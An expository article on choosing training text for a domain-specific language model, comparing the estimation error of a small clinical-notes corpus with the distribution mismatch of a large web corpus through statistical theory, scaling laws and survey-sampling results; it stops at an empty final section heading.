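# Generic or In-Domain Text? Estimation Error and Distribution Mismatch in Language Model Training

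## What are the two kinds of error, and how are they measured?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it by next-token prediction. The program takes in a passage, puts a probability on every possible next token, and adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) so that the token that really came next would have got a higher probability. Tokens are roughly chunks of words, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, puts it. In one collection of hospital notes, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, had 59.9 billion words and about 80 billion tokens, or 1.3 tokens a word. A million tokens is about ten books, by the reckoning of Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Need a Small Specialized Language Model?*

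Two kinds of training text are usually available for a language model of one field, such as medicine, tax law or a single programming language. A generic corpus is a very large body of mixed text, mostly from the web. An in-domain corpus is a smaller body of the kind of text the model will have to predict. The in-domain corpus is often too small to estimate the model's parameters well, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called estimation error. The generic corpus is large enough but consists mostly of text from outside the field, which causes distribution mismatch.

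Suppose a hospital group owns 300 million tokens of clinical notes and has access to a web corpus of 10 trillion tokens, about 33,000 times as many. It wants a model that predicts its own notes well, perhaps to help doctors draft them. The notes would fill about 3,000 books. There would be around 680,000 of them if their average length matched that of the notes Jiang and colleagues used.

Ten trillion tokens is an ordinary size for a web corpus today. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a cleaned selection of web pages, had 15 trillion tokens at its release and has since grown past 18.5 trillion (*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2026). RedPajama-v2, another web corpus, has about 30 trillion (*UltraX*, 2026). Such corpora are built from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026)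 estimates that Common Crawl likely has more than 100 trillion tokens, and that a model's training set typically has 200 billion to 20 trillion.

In-domain corpora vary far more in size. Jiang and colleagues had 80 billion clinical tokens from 180 million notes at NYU Langone Health in New York. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer*, had 166 billion tokens from over 60 million patient encounters at University of Florida Health. Few hospital systems have that much text. The German medical corpus in *The Word and the Way* (2026) includes 330,485 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a set of records from a Boston hospital that researchers everywhere can use. The translated summaries total 5.3 gigabytes, perhaps one or two billion tokens. Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues ran their experiments with only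 1, 8 and 64 million specialized tokens, since for some applications it is impractical to collect more than a few million.

### Loss and perplexity

The usual score for a language model is its cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that it gives each true next token. Suppose a note contains "patient denies chest pain", with each word a single token, and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 1.39, 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, and their average, 1.15, is the loss. "Chest" contributes half of the total because the model gave it a probability of only 0.1.

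Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 3.2. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among a little over three equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Because of the exponential, cutting the loss by 0.1 lowers perplexity by about 10 percent, whatever the starting loss.

The score is meaningful only on held-out text, which the developers kept out of training, because a model can do very well on its training text by memorizing it. Grangier, Katharopoulos and colleagues held out 20,000 documents per dataset. They report only perplexity, reasoning that it often goes along with performance on practical tasks. This is a reasonable assumption, but it can fail. As Jiang and colleagues trained their models on more text, accuracy on reading-comprehension questions rose, but predictions of outcomes such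 as readmission and death in hospital stayed near or below chance. Those predictions became good only after further training on labelled cases.

### Entropy, approximation error and estimation error

Statistical theory treats a corpus as a sample from a distribution. For the hospital group's notes, the distribution assigns a probability to every text that its doctors might write. Nobody can observe the distribution, so developers minimize the average loss on the sample and hope that this also lowers the loss over the whole distribution. An opinion poll similarly uses the answers of a thousand people to estimate those of a country.

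In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divided the error of any trained model into parts according to their causes. Grangier and Iter (2021), in *The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models*, applied the division to text:

loss = entropy + approximation error + estimation error

Entropy is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. It is above zero because writers have choices, and no model can get below it, however much data or computing power is used. A model family is every possible setting of the parameters in a network of a given design and size. Approximation error is the gap in loss between the ideal predictor and the best model in the family. Estimation error is the gap in loss between that best model and the one developers get by fitting a finite corpus.

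A better or larger model family shrinks approximation error but tends to raise estimation error on the same corpus, because more parameters give the model more ways to fit random features of the sample. More data shrinks estimation error. In the results that Bottou and Bousquet review, this error scales somewhere between 1/√n and 1/n for n training examples, so a tenfold larger corpus would leave between a third and a tenth of it. They derive their own bounds for models much simpler than a neural network, so for the hospital group the rates suggest only the shape of the curve. Grangier and Iter note that enough capacity and data can bring both errors arbitrarily close to zero, leaving only the entropy.

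Bottou and Bousquet also count an optimization error, which arises when training stops before finding the best parameters for its corpus. Its importance depends on whether data or computing time runs out first. Jiang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on 314.5 billion tokens in about 30 days on 64 high-end graphics processors, at a cost of roughly $180,000. At that rate, a single pass over the hospital group's notes would cost less than $200, and a single pass over the web corpus nearly $6 million. The group's training is therefore limited by data if it uses its notes and by its computing budget if it uses web text.

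A test measures only the total loss, not each of these parts, and the entropy of hospital notes is unknown. But when two models predict the same held-out notes, the entropy is the same for both, so any difference in loss is a difference in error. The group can also gauge estimation error by training the same network on 30 million, 100 million and then 300 million tokens of notes. The held-out loss falls along a curve, and the distance it still has to fall is a rough measure of the remaining estimation error.

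### Distribution mismatch

So far the training text and the text to predict have come from the same distribution. Write T for the target distribution, meaning the text that the model will have to predict in use, and D for the different distribution behind the generic corpus. A model that learns from D and then has to predict T has a loss with four parts:

loss on T = entropy of T + approximation error + distribution mismatch + estimation error

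Distribution mismatch is the extra loss on the target that would remain even with unlimited generic text. It exists because the best model of the web is not the best model of hospital notes. Grangier and Iter do not give it a term of its own. Their estimation error for a model trained on D and tested on T includes it. Separating the two makes sense because the remedies differ: another trillion web pages would reduce the estimation error and leave the mismatch where it was. (Strictly, the estimation part can now dip below zero, if a finite sample of the web happens to lean towards medical text.)

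If the hospital group uses the same network, entropy and approximation error are the same whichever corpus it trains on. Training on the notes alone adds the estimation error of a 300-million-token sample, but no mismatch if the notes are representative of future notes. Training on the web corpus adds the mismatch and very little estimation error.

The standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words, it is the extra loss that one pays for predicting text from one distribution with the probabilities of another. In symbols,

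KL(T ‖ D) = Σ T(y) · ln( T(y) / D(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible text y, and T(y) and D(y) are its probabilities under the two distributions. The formula works equally well for a single next token. Suppose that in hospital notes the word "patient" leads to "denies" half the time, while on the web it does so one time in ten, and lump all other continuations together. A predictor with the hospital's probabilities has a loss of 0.69 on the notes. One with the web's probabilities has a loss of 1.20, and the difference, 0.51, is the KL divergence. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37, so the order matters. T comes first because the model has to predict the hospital's text.

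If the model family could reproduce the web distribution exactly, the mismatch would equal KL(T ‖ D), the same quantity Grangier and Iter use to bound the loss of a model trained on plentiful generic text. A real model does better than word counts suggest because it can recognize a hospital note from its first lines and adjust its predictions, provided the web corpus contained enough such notes to learn from. That depends on the corpus's coverage share, the fraction of its text that belongs to the target domain.

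### Bias and variance

These two kinds of error correspond to what statisticians call bias and variance. Bias is the part of an error that persists whichever sample is drawn, and variance is the part that changes from one sample to the next. Mismatch is a bias because ten models trained on different samples of the web would tend to misjudge hospital notes in the same way, and training on more generic text would not fix this. Estimation error falls under variance, since ten models trained on different 300-million-token samples of notes would each make different errors.

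Bias and variance correspond to approximation and estimation error more loosely than textbooks often suggest. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), for example, gives variance as the statistician's name for estimation error and bias as the name for approximation error. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, proved that the terms are not equivalent for a broad family of losses that includes KL divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant. Approximation error is one component of bias, and estimation error contributes to both bias and variance. In one of their experiments, with decision trees that predict a number, the bias fell to zero once the trees were more than six levels deep, although even the best tree of that depth could not fit the true pattern. A negative contribution from estimation error had cancelled the approximation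 error. The looser usage is adequate for choosing a corpus, because more hospital notes reduce estimation error as a whole, however it divides between bias and variance.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and continued pretraining

The hospital group can use both corpora. Pretraining is next-token training from scratch on a very large corpus, usually a generic one. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a small target dataset. Continued pretraining continues next-token training of a pretrained model on a large body of domain text.

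Lyu and colleagues took the third route. They continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available general model with eight billion parameters, on 282 billion tokens. The Florida notes made up 166 billion of these tokens, more than half, and FineWeb made up 56 billion, about a fifth. Jiang and colleagues pretrained from scratch on a mixture of their clinical notes and 627 billion tokens of internet text, then fine-tuned on hospital records with known outcomes.

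Fine-tuning also lets developers trade one error against the other. Grangier and Iter point out that after a few steps the parameters are still close to those of the generic model, and that after many steps they approach those that training on the in-domain corpus alone would produce. Longer fine-tuning therefore reduces the distribution mismatch but increases the estimation error.

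## When does a small matching corpus beat a large mismatched one in theory?

Suppose the hospital group trains the same network once on its notes and once on the web text. Entropy and approximation error are the same for both models, so the choice depends on how much each model's loss on T exceeds that of the best model in the family.

For the model trained on notes, this gap is the estimation error of a small sample. For the web-trained model it also includes the distribution mismatch, and Grangier and Iter leave both in one term. To separate them, take the model that the network would become after training on unlimited web text, and call it the web-optimal model. Then

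gap = (web-optimal loss on T − best loss on T) + (actual loss on T − web-optimal loss on T)

The first bracket is the distribution mismatch, and the second is the estimation error of a finite web corpus. *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of business forecasting that similarly separates the "domain gap" left by synthetic pretraining data from the error due to having few real observations.

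### The consistency argument

Grangier and Iter first show that in-domain training wins once there is enough in-domain data. They rely on statistical consistency, which means that a large enough sample brings the estimation error below any positive number, with a probability as close to one as desired. For a fixed web corpus, the web-trained model's gap is a fixed positive number. As the collection of notes grows, the estimation error of the notes-trained model shrinks towards zero, so at some size it drops below that number and stays there.

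The argument holds only if the mismatch is above zero. If the web-optimal model predicted hospital notes as well as any model in the family could, training on more web text could always match training on more notes. The argument also doesn't give the corpus size at which the crossover occurs, which could be a million tokens or a trillion, depending on how large the mismatch is and how fast the estimation error falls.

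### Theorem 1 and its proof

Grangier and Iter bound the size of the mismatch in their Theorem 1. For a large enough network and a large enough generic corpus, with probability at least 1 − ε,

loss on T of the model trained on D ≤ H(T) + KL(T ‖ D) + ε

Here H(T) is the entropy of the target text and ε is any small positive number. The sum H(T) + KL(T ‖ D) is the loss that a perfect predictor of web text would have on hospital notes. So the theorem means that a model that has learned the web almost perfectly will do almost no worse on the notes than the perfect predictor would.

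The proof has two steps. In the first, enough capacity and data bring the model's loss on D within ε of D's entropy, so the KL divergence between D and the model is below ε. This follows directly from the assumptions. The second step extends this result from D to T, and it contains three errors.

- **The sign.** The loss is minus the average log-probability, and the proof drops the minus. It then argues that the model's probability for a text cannot be far above D's. With the minus restored, that puts a floor under the loss on T, whereas the theorem needs a ceiling. A ceiling requires the opposite fact, that the model's probability is never far below D's.
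- **Pinsker's inequality.** This standard result turns a small KL divergence into a small difference in probabilities. The proof quotes the limit on the difference as 2·KL². The correct limit is √(KL/2), as Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, give it. Compare a fair coin with one that lands heads 57 percent of the time. The KL divergence is 0.0099 and the probabilities differ by 0.07. The correct limit is just above 0.07, and the misquoted one is 0.0002.
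- **The rarest text.** The error term contains m, one divided by the smallest probability that D gives to any text. But the proof ranges over all finite texts, of which there are infinitely many. Their probabilities add up to one, so some must be as close to zero as one likes. Then m is infinite, and so is the bound.

The theorem does hold if the set of possible texts is finite and D gives every one of them some probability. The model's probability for each text is then at least D's minus √(ε/2), where ε is the KL divergence on D. Let m be one over the smallest probability D gives any text. If m√(ε/2) is below one, the loss on T exceeds H(T) + KL(T ‖ D) by at most −ln(1 − m√(ε/2)). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of 100 tokens, the rarest text has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so ε would have to fall below roughly 10⁻⁹⁴⁰, which no training run will come near.

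Grangier and Iter conclude that, of two generic corpora, the one with the lower KL divergence from the target is better in the long run. This holds in the limit where the model reproduces its corpus exactly and the loss on T equals H(T) + KL(T ‖ D). For a real network, the theorem would only rank upper bounds on the two losses, and the corpus with the lower bound could still produce the worse model.

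### Does low loss on D guarantee low loss on T?

A low average loss on the training corpus D does not ensure a low loss on the target text T if D contains little text like T. Suppose clinical notes make up one token in 100,000 of a web corpus, and a model predicts everything else as well as possible but has a loss on clinical notes 5 nats above the best achievable. Its perplexity on those notes is then about 150 times higher than it could be, which would make it useless to a hospital. But its average loss over the web corpus rises by only 0.00005, too little for a developer to notice.

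Hanneke and Kpotufe address this question with the weak modulus of transfer, which is the largest excess loss on the target T among all models whose excess loss on the source D is at most ε. A model's excess loss is its loss above that of the best model in the family. As ε shrinks to zero, the modulus shrinks to the worst-case mismatch, which is the largest excess loss on the target among the models that are best on the source.

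If the same context leads to the same next-token probabilities in both distributions, and the model family contains the ideal predictor, then the excess loss on T is at most C times the excess loss on D. Here C is the largest factor by which any context is more common in T than in D. If the web corpus has a coverage share of c, then C is at most 1/c. With a coverage share of 1 percent, a model within 0.001 of the best loss on the web is within 0.1 of the best loss on the notes. With a share of one in 100,000, the bound guarantees the same 0.1 on the notes only if the model is within 0.000001 of the best loss on the web.

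This is a worst case, and models usually do better because much of what they learn from other English text also helps with clinical text. But the hospital group cannot infer its loss on clinical notes from a good score on web text, so it has to measure that loss on held-out notes.

### The crossover in the simplest case

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, use an example in which every error has an exact formula. The task is to estimate d unknown numbers. Each in-domain example is a noisy reading of all d of them, with a noise variance of 1. Each generic example is an equally noisy reading of slightly different numbers, and Δ² is the sum of the squared differences. With n in-domain and m generic examples, the expected squared errors are

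in-domain only: d/n

generic only: Δ² + d/m

unweighted pool: (m/(n+m))² Δ² + d/(n+m)

The first formula contains only estimation error, since averaging n readings leaves a variance of 1/n in each of the d numbers. The second adds a mismatch of Δ², which does not depend on m. In the pool, the generic examples make up m/(n+m) of the data and pull the average that fraction of the way towards the wrong answer.

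Suppose d = 1,000, Δ² = 0.05 and there are a million generic examples. The mismatch is slight, since each number is off by only about 0.007.

| In-domain examples | In-domain only | Generic only | Unweighted pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 19,600 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.042 |

The crossover size is about 19,600, meaning the million generic examples are worth about that many in-domain examples. Even infinitely many generic examples would be worth only d/Δ² = 20,000 in-domain ones. Doubling the number of unknowns, d, or halving the mismatch, Δ², roughly doubles the crossover size.

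Pooling the two corpora is slightly better than using either alone when they are about equally good, and it stays slightly ahead of in-domain data alone until n reaches about 20,400, after which it is worse. At n = 100,000, pooling has four times the error of in-domain data alone, because generic examples still outnumber in-domain ones ten to one. Increasing the generic corpus to ten million examples raises the pool's error at n = 100,000 from 0.042 to 0.049. Jain and colleagues saw the same tendency in real text when they trained neural networks to judge the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, with Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the generic data. Adding more Rotten Tomatoes reviews could make the unweighted pool worse. A well-chosen weight on each corpus removes the problem.

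### Why the crossover lies far out for language models

In the example above the estimation error falls as 1/n. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, show that the same holds for the simplest language model, a bigram table, which predicts each token from the one before it by counting pairs. Large neural networks learn more slowly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla models, has the loss of a network with N parameters after D training tokens as

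loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The three terms correspond to entropy, approximation error and estimation error, and E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to many training runs. (D is a number of tokens in this formula only.)

Suppose in-domain text follows such a curve, so that a model trained on n tokens of notes has an estimation error of B/n^β, and suppose the generic corpus is so large that only its mismatch M matters. The two options tie when B/n^β = M, and so

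crossover size = (B/M)^(1/β)

Halving the mismatch multiplies the crossover size by 2^(1/β), which is a factor of 2 at β = 1 and about 10 at β = 0.3.

Published values of β for language models are near 0.3 or somewhat higher. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) gives 0.28 for the original Chinchilla fit and 0.37 for a fit to reconstructed data from the same runs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives 0.353 for C4, a filtered web corpus. Barkeshli and colleagues found exponents of about 0.5 for much smaller, two-layer transformers trained on FineWeb-edu, a selection of educational web pages.

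| Exponent β | Where it comes from | Effect of halving the mismatch on the crossover size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean estimation; bigram table | × 2 |
| 0.5 | Two-layer transformers, FineWeb-edu | × 4 |
| 0.37 | Chinchilla runs, refitted | × 6.5 |
| 0.353 | C4 | × 7.1 |
| 0.28 | Chinchilla, as published | × 12 |

Researchers disagree about why the exponents take these values. Liu and Gore argue that β is always about one third, because of how networks turn scores into probabilities, and that the kind of text changes only the constant B. Barkeshli and colleagues found a β of 0.75 when they trained transformers on random walks through an artificial network of nodes. They also argue that the three-term Chinchilla formula often fits the data much worse than separate curves for each model size do. The exponent is uncertain, but for large models trained on real text the factor is well over 2 under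 every estimate above.

The constants fitted to C4 allow a rough calculation for the hospital group. They give an estimation error of about 1,488/n^0.353, which is 1.5 at 300 million tokens. On these numbers, training on the notes alone would be better only if the web-trained model's excess loss on them were greater than 1.5, which would make it a very poor model. The crossover would come at about 1 billion tokens if that excess loss were 1.0, 7 billion if it were 0.5, 50 billion if it were 0.25, and around 680 billion if it were 0.1. The 80 billion clinical tokens that Jiang and colleagues had in New York would be enough for an excess loss of 0.25 but far too few for 0.1.

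These crossover sizes may be too large for hospital notes, which are more repetitive than web pages and so probably easier to learn. If B were half as large for notes, they would all be about seven times smaller. The figure for 300 million tokens is the least reliable, since these power laws often fail for short training runs. Liu and Gore excluded runs on the smallest datasets from their fit to the Chinchilla data for this reason. The fits also describe models that see each token once, and a small corpus can yield more if the model passes over it several times.

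### Exchange rates between source and target data

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, study models that predict a number as a weighted sum of inputs. Covariate shift means that the mismatched source data and the matching target data have different input distributions but the same relation between input and output. They prove that, for a large class of such problems, on the order of N² source examples are enough to match N target examples. About a million source examples would then be enough to match a thousand target examples.

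The proof assumes that the same weights are best for both source and target, and that the signal is not too large relative to the noise. It also assumes that the inputs vary along the same basic directions in both, and that the source inputs vary strongly along the directions in which the target inputs vary most. N² source examples are sufficient but not always necessary, since N would be enough if the two distributions were identical.

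In simulations by Wu and colleagues, source data became less useful as its strongest directions matched the target's less well. They used 200 input dimensions and worsened the match by reversing the order of the 5, 10 or 20 strongest directions in the source. With 5 reversed, training on source data alone worked as well as training on target data. With 10, it did clearly worse, but a small amount of fine-tuning on target data closed the gap. With 20, source data hardly helped, and fine-tuning needed nearly as many target examples as training on target data from scratch.

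Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, treat classification, where a model sorts inputs into two groups. Their measure of mismatch is the transfer exponent, written ρ. It is the smallest number for which, with some constant C,

(excess error on the target)^ρ ≤ C × (excess error on the source)

holds for every classifier in the family. Imagine that the correct rule splits a line at zero, and that target inputs are spread evenly along the line while source inputs thin out steadily as they approach zero. A classifier that splits the line at 0.1 instead gets 10 percent of target inputs wrong but only about 1 percent of source inputs. Source data rarely reveal errors near the boundary, and ρ is 2.

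If labels are equally noisy in the source and target data, n source examples are worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples. A million source examples are then worth about a million target examples at ρ = 1, a thousand at ρ = 2 and a hundred at ρ = 3. The ρ = 2 case agrees with the N² rate for linear regression. ρ can also be below 1, in which case source data are worth more than the same amount of target data. Hanneke and Kpotufe give the example of clean laboratory data as the source and noisy field data as the target.

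However unfavourable these exchange rates are, a large enough source corpus can match a target sample of any size, whereas the mean-estimation example had a ceiling of 20,000. This is because both results assume that the same model is best for source and target. When Hanneke and Kpotufe drop that assumption, the error from training on the source gains a term for the distribution mismatch, which is the best source model's excess error on the target. Once the source corpus is large, this term sets the ceiling.

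Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that, in their classification setting, no method that uses both samples can beat one that uses only the more informative sample by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This would suggest choosing one corpus rather than combining them. Their later work shows that combining samples can help when some predictors do well on the source for the wrong reasons, such as an image classifier that relies on the colour of the background. A few target examples can rule out these predictors, and a large source sample can then be used to choose the best of the rest. Learning from both samples is then faster than learning from either alone. They also prove that combining samples cannot give this advantage when the loss and the model family are both convex, as in linear regression.

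Wu and colleagues nevertheless construct a linear regression in which pretraining on the source and then fine-tuning on the target needs far less data than training on either alone. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of one in a million takes a trillion source examples or a billion target examples, but only about 14 million source and 190 million target examples when the two are combined. The source almost never varies in one of the two directions that matter, while the target varies weakly in the other and in many irrelevant ones. This is compatible with Hanneke and Kpotufe's result, which concerns what any method can guarantee over all problems with a given degree of mismatch, because Wu and colleagues calculate the error on one particular problem. Their result is more encouraging for a developer, who has only one problem to solve.

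### Which assumptions language models break

Both exchange rates and the ceiling of 1/c assume that the same predictor is best for web and hospital text. For a language model, this means that a given context should have the same continuations in both. The assumption fails for short contexts, where, for example, "denies" follows "patient" five times as often in clinical notes as on the web. It is closer to true for longer contexts, because when web text reads like a clinical note, it mostly continues as a doctor would write it. It also fails for abbreviations and templates that one hospital uses and nobody has put online, and that mismatch remains however large the web corpus is.

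Wu and colleagues study linear regression, and the consistency argument relies on the assumption that training finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the corpus. A language model is a nonlinear network with billions of parameters, and its developers stop training when the budget runs out. Its errors therefore depend on the order and number of training steps, which the formulas for the two corpora leave out.

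The results on transfer exponents rely on a classifier's error lying between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit. A model that gives the true next token a probability of one in a billion has a loss of 20.7 on that token. Differences in probability that are too small to matter for classification can therefore greatly increase the loss on T, which causes a problem for the proof of Theorem 1.

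The sample size in the proofs is the number of independently drawn examples. The 300 million tokens of notes come from about 680,000 documents, many of which describe the same patients and repeat each other's sentences, so they amount to far fewer than 300 million independent examples. Web pages also repeat one another, so token counts overstate the number of independent examples in both corpora, but by different amounts.

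## What makes a corpus representative of a domain?

A token count also doesn't show how the text was selected. The hospital group's notes include nearly everything its doctors wrote, whereas a web corpus includes only what people chose to publish and a crawler reached. Pollsters who rely on volunteers face the same problem, and survey statisticians have worked out how much it reduces accuracy.

### Meng's identity

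Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, set out to answer a question from official statistics. Which deserves more trust, a 1 percent survey to which 60 percent of people respond, or administrative records that cover 80 percent of the population but are not a random sample? His answer rests on an identity for the error of an average:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

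Here f is the fraction of the population that is in the sample, so the middle factor measures data quantity. The standard deviation of the answers across the population, σ, measures the difficulty of the problem, because if everyone would give the same answer, one respondent would be enough. The data defect correlation, ρ, measures data quality. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. (Hanneke and Kpotufe use the same letter for the transfer exponent, which is unrelated.) The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample, however collected, as long as the recorded answers are true.

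In a random sample, only chance makes ρ differ from zero, and its typical size is 1/√N for a population of N people. For the 231 million Americans who could vote in 2016, that is about 0.00007. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, ρ can be much larger.

Meng guessed that all the polls in the last weeks before the 2016 presidential election together reached at most 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Suppose that half of all voters supported Donald Trump, and that 0.95 percent of his supporters answered a poll, against 1.05 percent of everyone else. Then ρ is −0.005, and the polls underestimate his support by 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 0.025, which gives 47.5 percent. A random sample of n voters has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which is 0.025 when n is 400, so the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones. This ρ is realistic, since Meng estimated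 about −0.005 for Trump's supporters by comparing a large online survey with the election results.

A pollster who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but the correct margin is about 5 points. If more people answered in the same proportions, the error would stay at 2.5 points while the reported margin kept shrinking. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

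### Effective sample size

The figure of 400 is an effective sample size, the number of representative examples that would give the same error as the biased sample. Setting the error in Meng's identity equal to that of a random sample gives

effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

The number of answers enters the formula only through f, the share of the population that answered. With a ρ of 0.05, answers from half of all American voters, about 115 million people, would give an estimate no more accurate than one from 400 random answers. Better data help quickly because ρ is squared in the formula, so reducing it by a fifth raises the effective sample size by more than half.

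Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, call this quantity the bias-adjusted effective sample size. Leslie Kish's older effective sample size counts only the extra variance that comes from weighting some answers more than others. Bradley and colleagues studied 2021 surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, which they could check against official dose counts. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points in May. In April its effective sample size was below 10. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by about 4 points in May. The larger survey was also less accurate in India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, where a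 survey with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37 percent, compared with 14 percent for one with 2,700.

Correcting the proportions of known groups did not make the surveys accurate. The Facebook survey had too few people without a college degree and did not adjust for education, which explains part of its error. But the US Census Bureau's survey adjusted for both education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May. Respondents probably differed from nonrespondents of the same education and race.

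A large dataset can still be more accurate than a small survey if it covers most of the population. By Meng's calculation, the 80 percent records are more accurate than the 1 percent survey unless their ρ is more than 26 times as large as the survey's. At 50 percent coverage, the limit would be 13 times. A web corpus can't gain this advantage, because the text that doctors might write has no fixed size, and no corpus can hold 80 percent of it.

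### From averages to next-token probabilities

Meng's identity is about a single average, whereas a language model estimates separate next-token probabilities for each context. Recipes and football reports may outnumber clinical notes ten thousand to one in a web corpus without changing what follows "patient denies chest", because they rarely contain those words. The estimate is biased only if the phrase continues differently in the web corpus than in the hospital's notes. A corpus can therefore be good training text even if its mix of subjects would make a poll inaccurate.

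Meng also points out that data quality depends on the purpose, so a dataset can be excellent for one question and useless for another. For next-token prediction in a given domain, the quality of a generic corpus depends on whether it has the wrong proportions, lacks coverage of the domain, or contains the same contexts with different meanings.

If a corpus contains text from the domain, such as clinical notes, but in too small a proportion, the model's predictions lean towards more common kinds of text. This lasts only until the first lines of a note are enough to identify it as one.

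When a corpus contains no text from a domain, such as one hospital's private templates, the model can only extrapolate from related text.

Meaning changes when the same context has different continuations in the two kinds of text. On a cardiology ward, "MS" usually stands for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, while on a health website it usually stands for multiple sclerosis. If the surrounding words do not show which is meant, a model trained on the web will predict text about the wrong disease. This is the case where the lesson from surveys applies fully, because more web text would make the model more certain of the wrong continuation.

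### The coverage bound

The cost of wrong proportions has an upper limit that is easy to derive. Suppose that a share π of the documents in the generic corpus follow the target distribution T, and that the rest follow some other distribution Q. (This is the coverage share, counted in documents.) Then for every possible document y,

D(y) = π T(y) + (1 − π) Q(y) ≥ π T(y)

because the term with Q cannot be negative. So T(y)/D(y) is never more than 1/π. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, and therefore

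KL(T ‖ D) ≤ ln(1/π) per document

If one document in 10,000 in a corpus follows the target distribution T, a model that matches the corpus exactly has an expected loss on T at most 9.2 nats per document higher than a model that matches T. Over a 1,000-token document, that is about 0.009 nats per token, which raises perplexity by less than 1 percent.

The limit is low because a domain's rarity adds to the model's loss only once per document. Before the first word, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 (9.2 nats) against a clinical note. If each token of a note is on average e times (about 2.7 times) as likely in clinical text as elsewhere, the odds are even after about nine tokens, and soon afterwards the model predicts almost as if it had trained on notes alone. The limit per token is higher for short documents, because the 9.2 nats are spread over fewer tokens. Jiang and colleagues' notes averaged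 about 440 tokens, for which the limit would be 0.021 nats per token.

| Share of documents that follow T | Limit per document (nats) | Limit per token, 1,000-token documents | In-domain tokens in a 10-trillion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0.005 | 100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.009 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 0.014 | 10 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 18.4 | 0.018 | 100,000 |

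From the top row to the bottom, the domain becomes a million times rarer, so the number of in-domain tokens falls by a factor of a million, but the bound on the mismatch only quadruples. For a domain that is rare but public, the main difficulty is therefore estimation error. The bound, like Theorem 1, is for a predictor that reproduces D exactly, whereas a real model has to learn the domain from the in-domain tokens in the corpus and whatever it can transfer from other text.

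If a domain whose text is public makes up a share π of a generic corpus of m tokens, the corpus contains about πm in-domain tokens, and this count can be compared with the size of a separate in-domain corpus. At a share of one in 10,000, a web corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains a billion in-domain tokens. A developer with 300 million in-domain tokens has less than a third as many and lacks all the other text, so there is little reason to expect training on the 300 million alone to work better. At one in a million, the web corpus contains only 10 million in-domain tokens, and the developer's collection is 30 times larger. Which corpus works better then depends on how much the model learns from the rest of the web. The comparison is only rough, because a small network may use its limited capacity on common kinds of text and predict the rare domain badly even with a billion tokens of it.

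Often the web has text that resembles the target without following the same distribution. Let T′ be the distribution of this similar text and π its share. The same steps give

KL(T ‖ D) ≤ ln(1/π) + KL(T ‖ T′)

The first term is the extra loss from wrong proportions, which is added once per document. The second is the extra loss from changed meaning, which grows with document length, so in long documents small differences in usage can matter more than extreme rarity. Suppose that one token in 20 comes after a context where the web's probabilities are as far off as in the earlier example of "denies" after "patient", where the extra loss was 0.51 nats. Over 1,000 tokens that adds up to 25.5 nats, nearly three times the extra loss from the domain being one document in 10,000.

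None of this helps the hospital group with its own notes. Privacy law keeps such notes off the public web, so π is close to zero and ln(1/π) is too large to be useful. The mismatch may still be small, since ln(1/π) is only an upper limit. The web has published case reports, medical textbooks and a few sample notes for students, which may serve as T′. But KL(T ‖ T′) is unknown for them, so the group still has to test a web-trained model on its notes.

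### What the web leaves out

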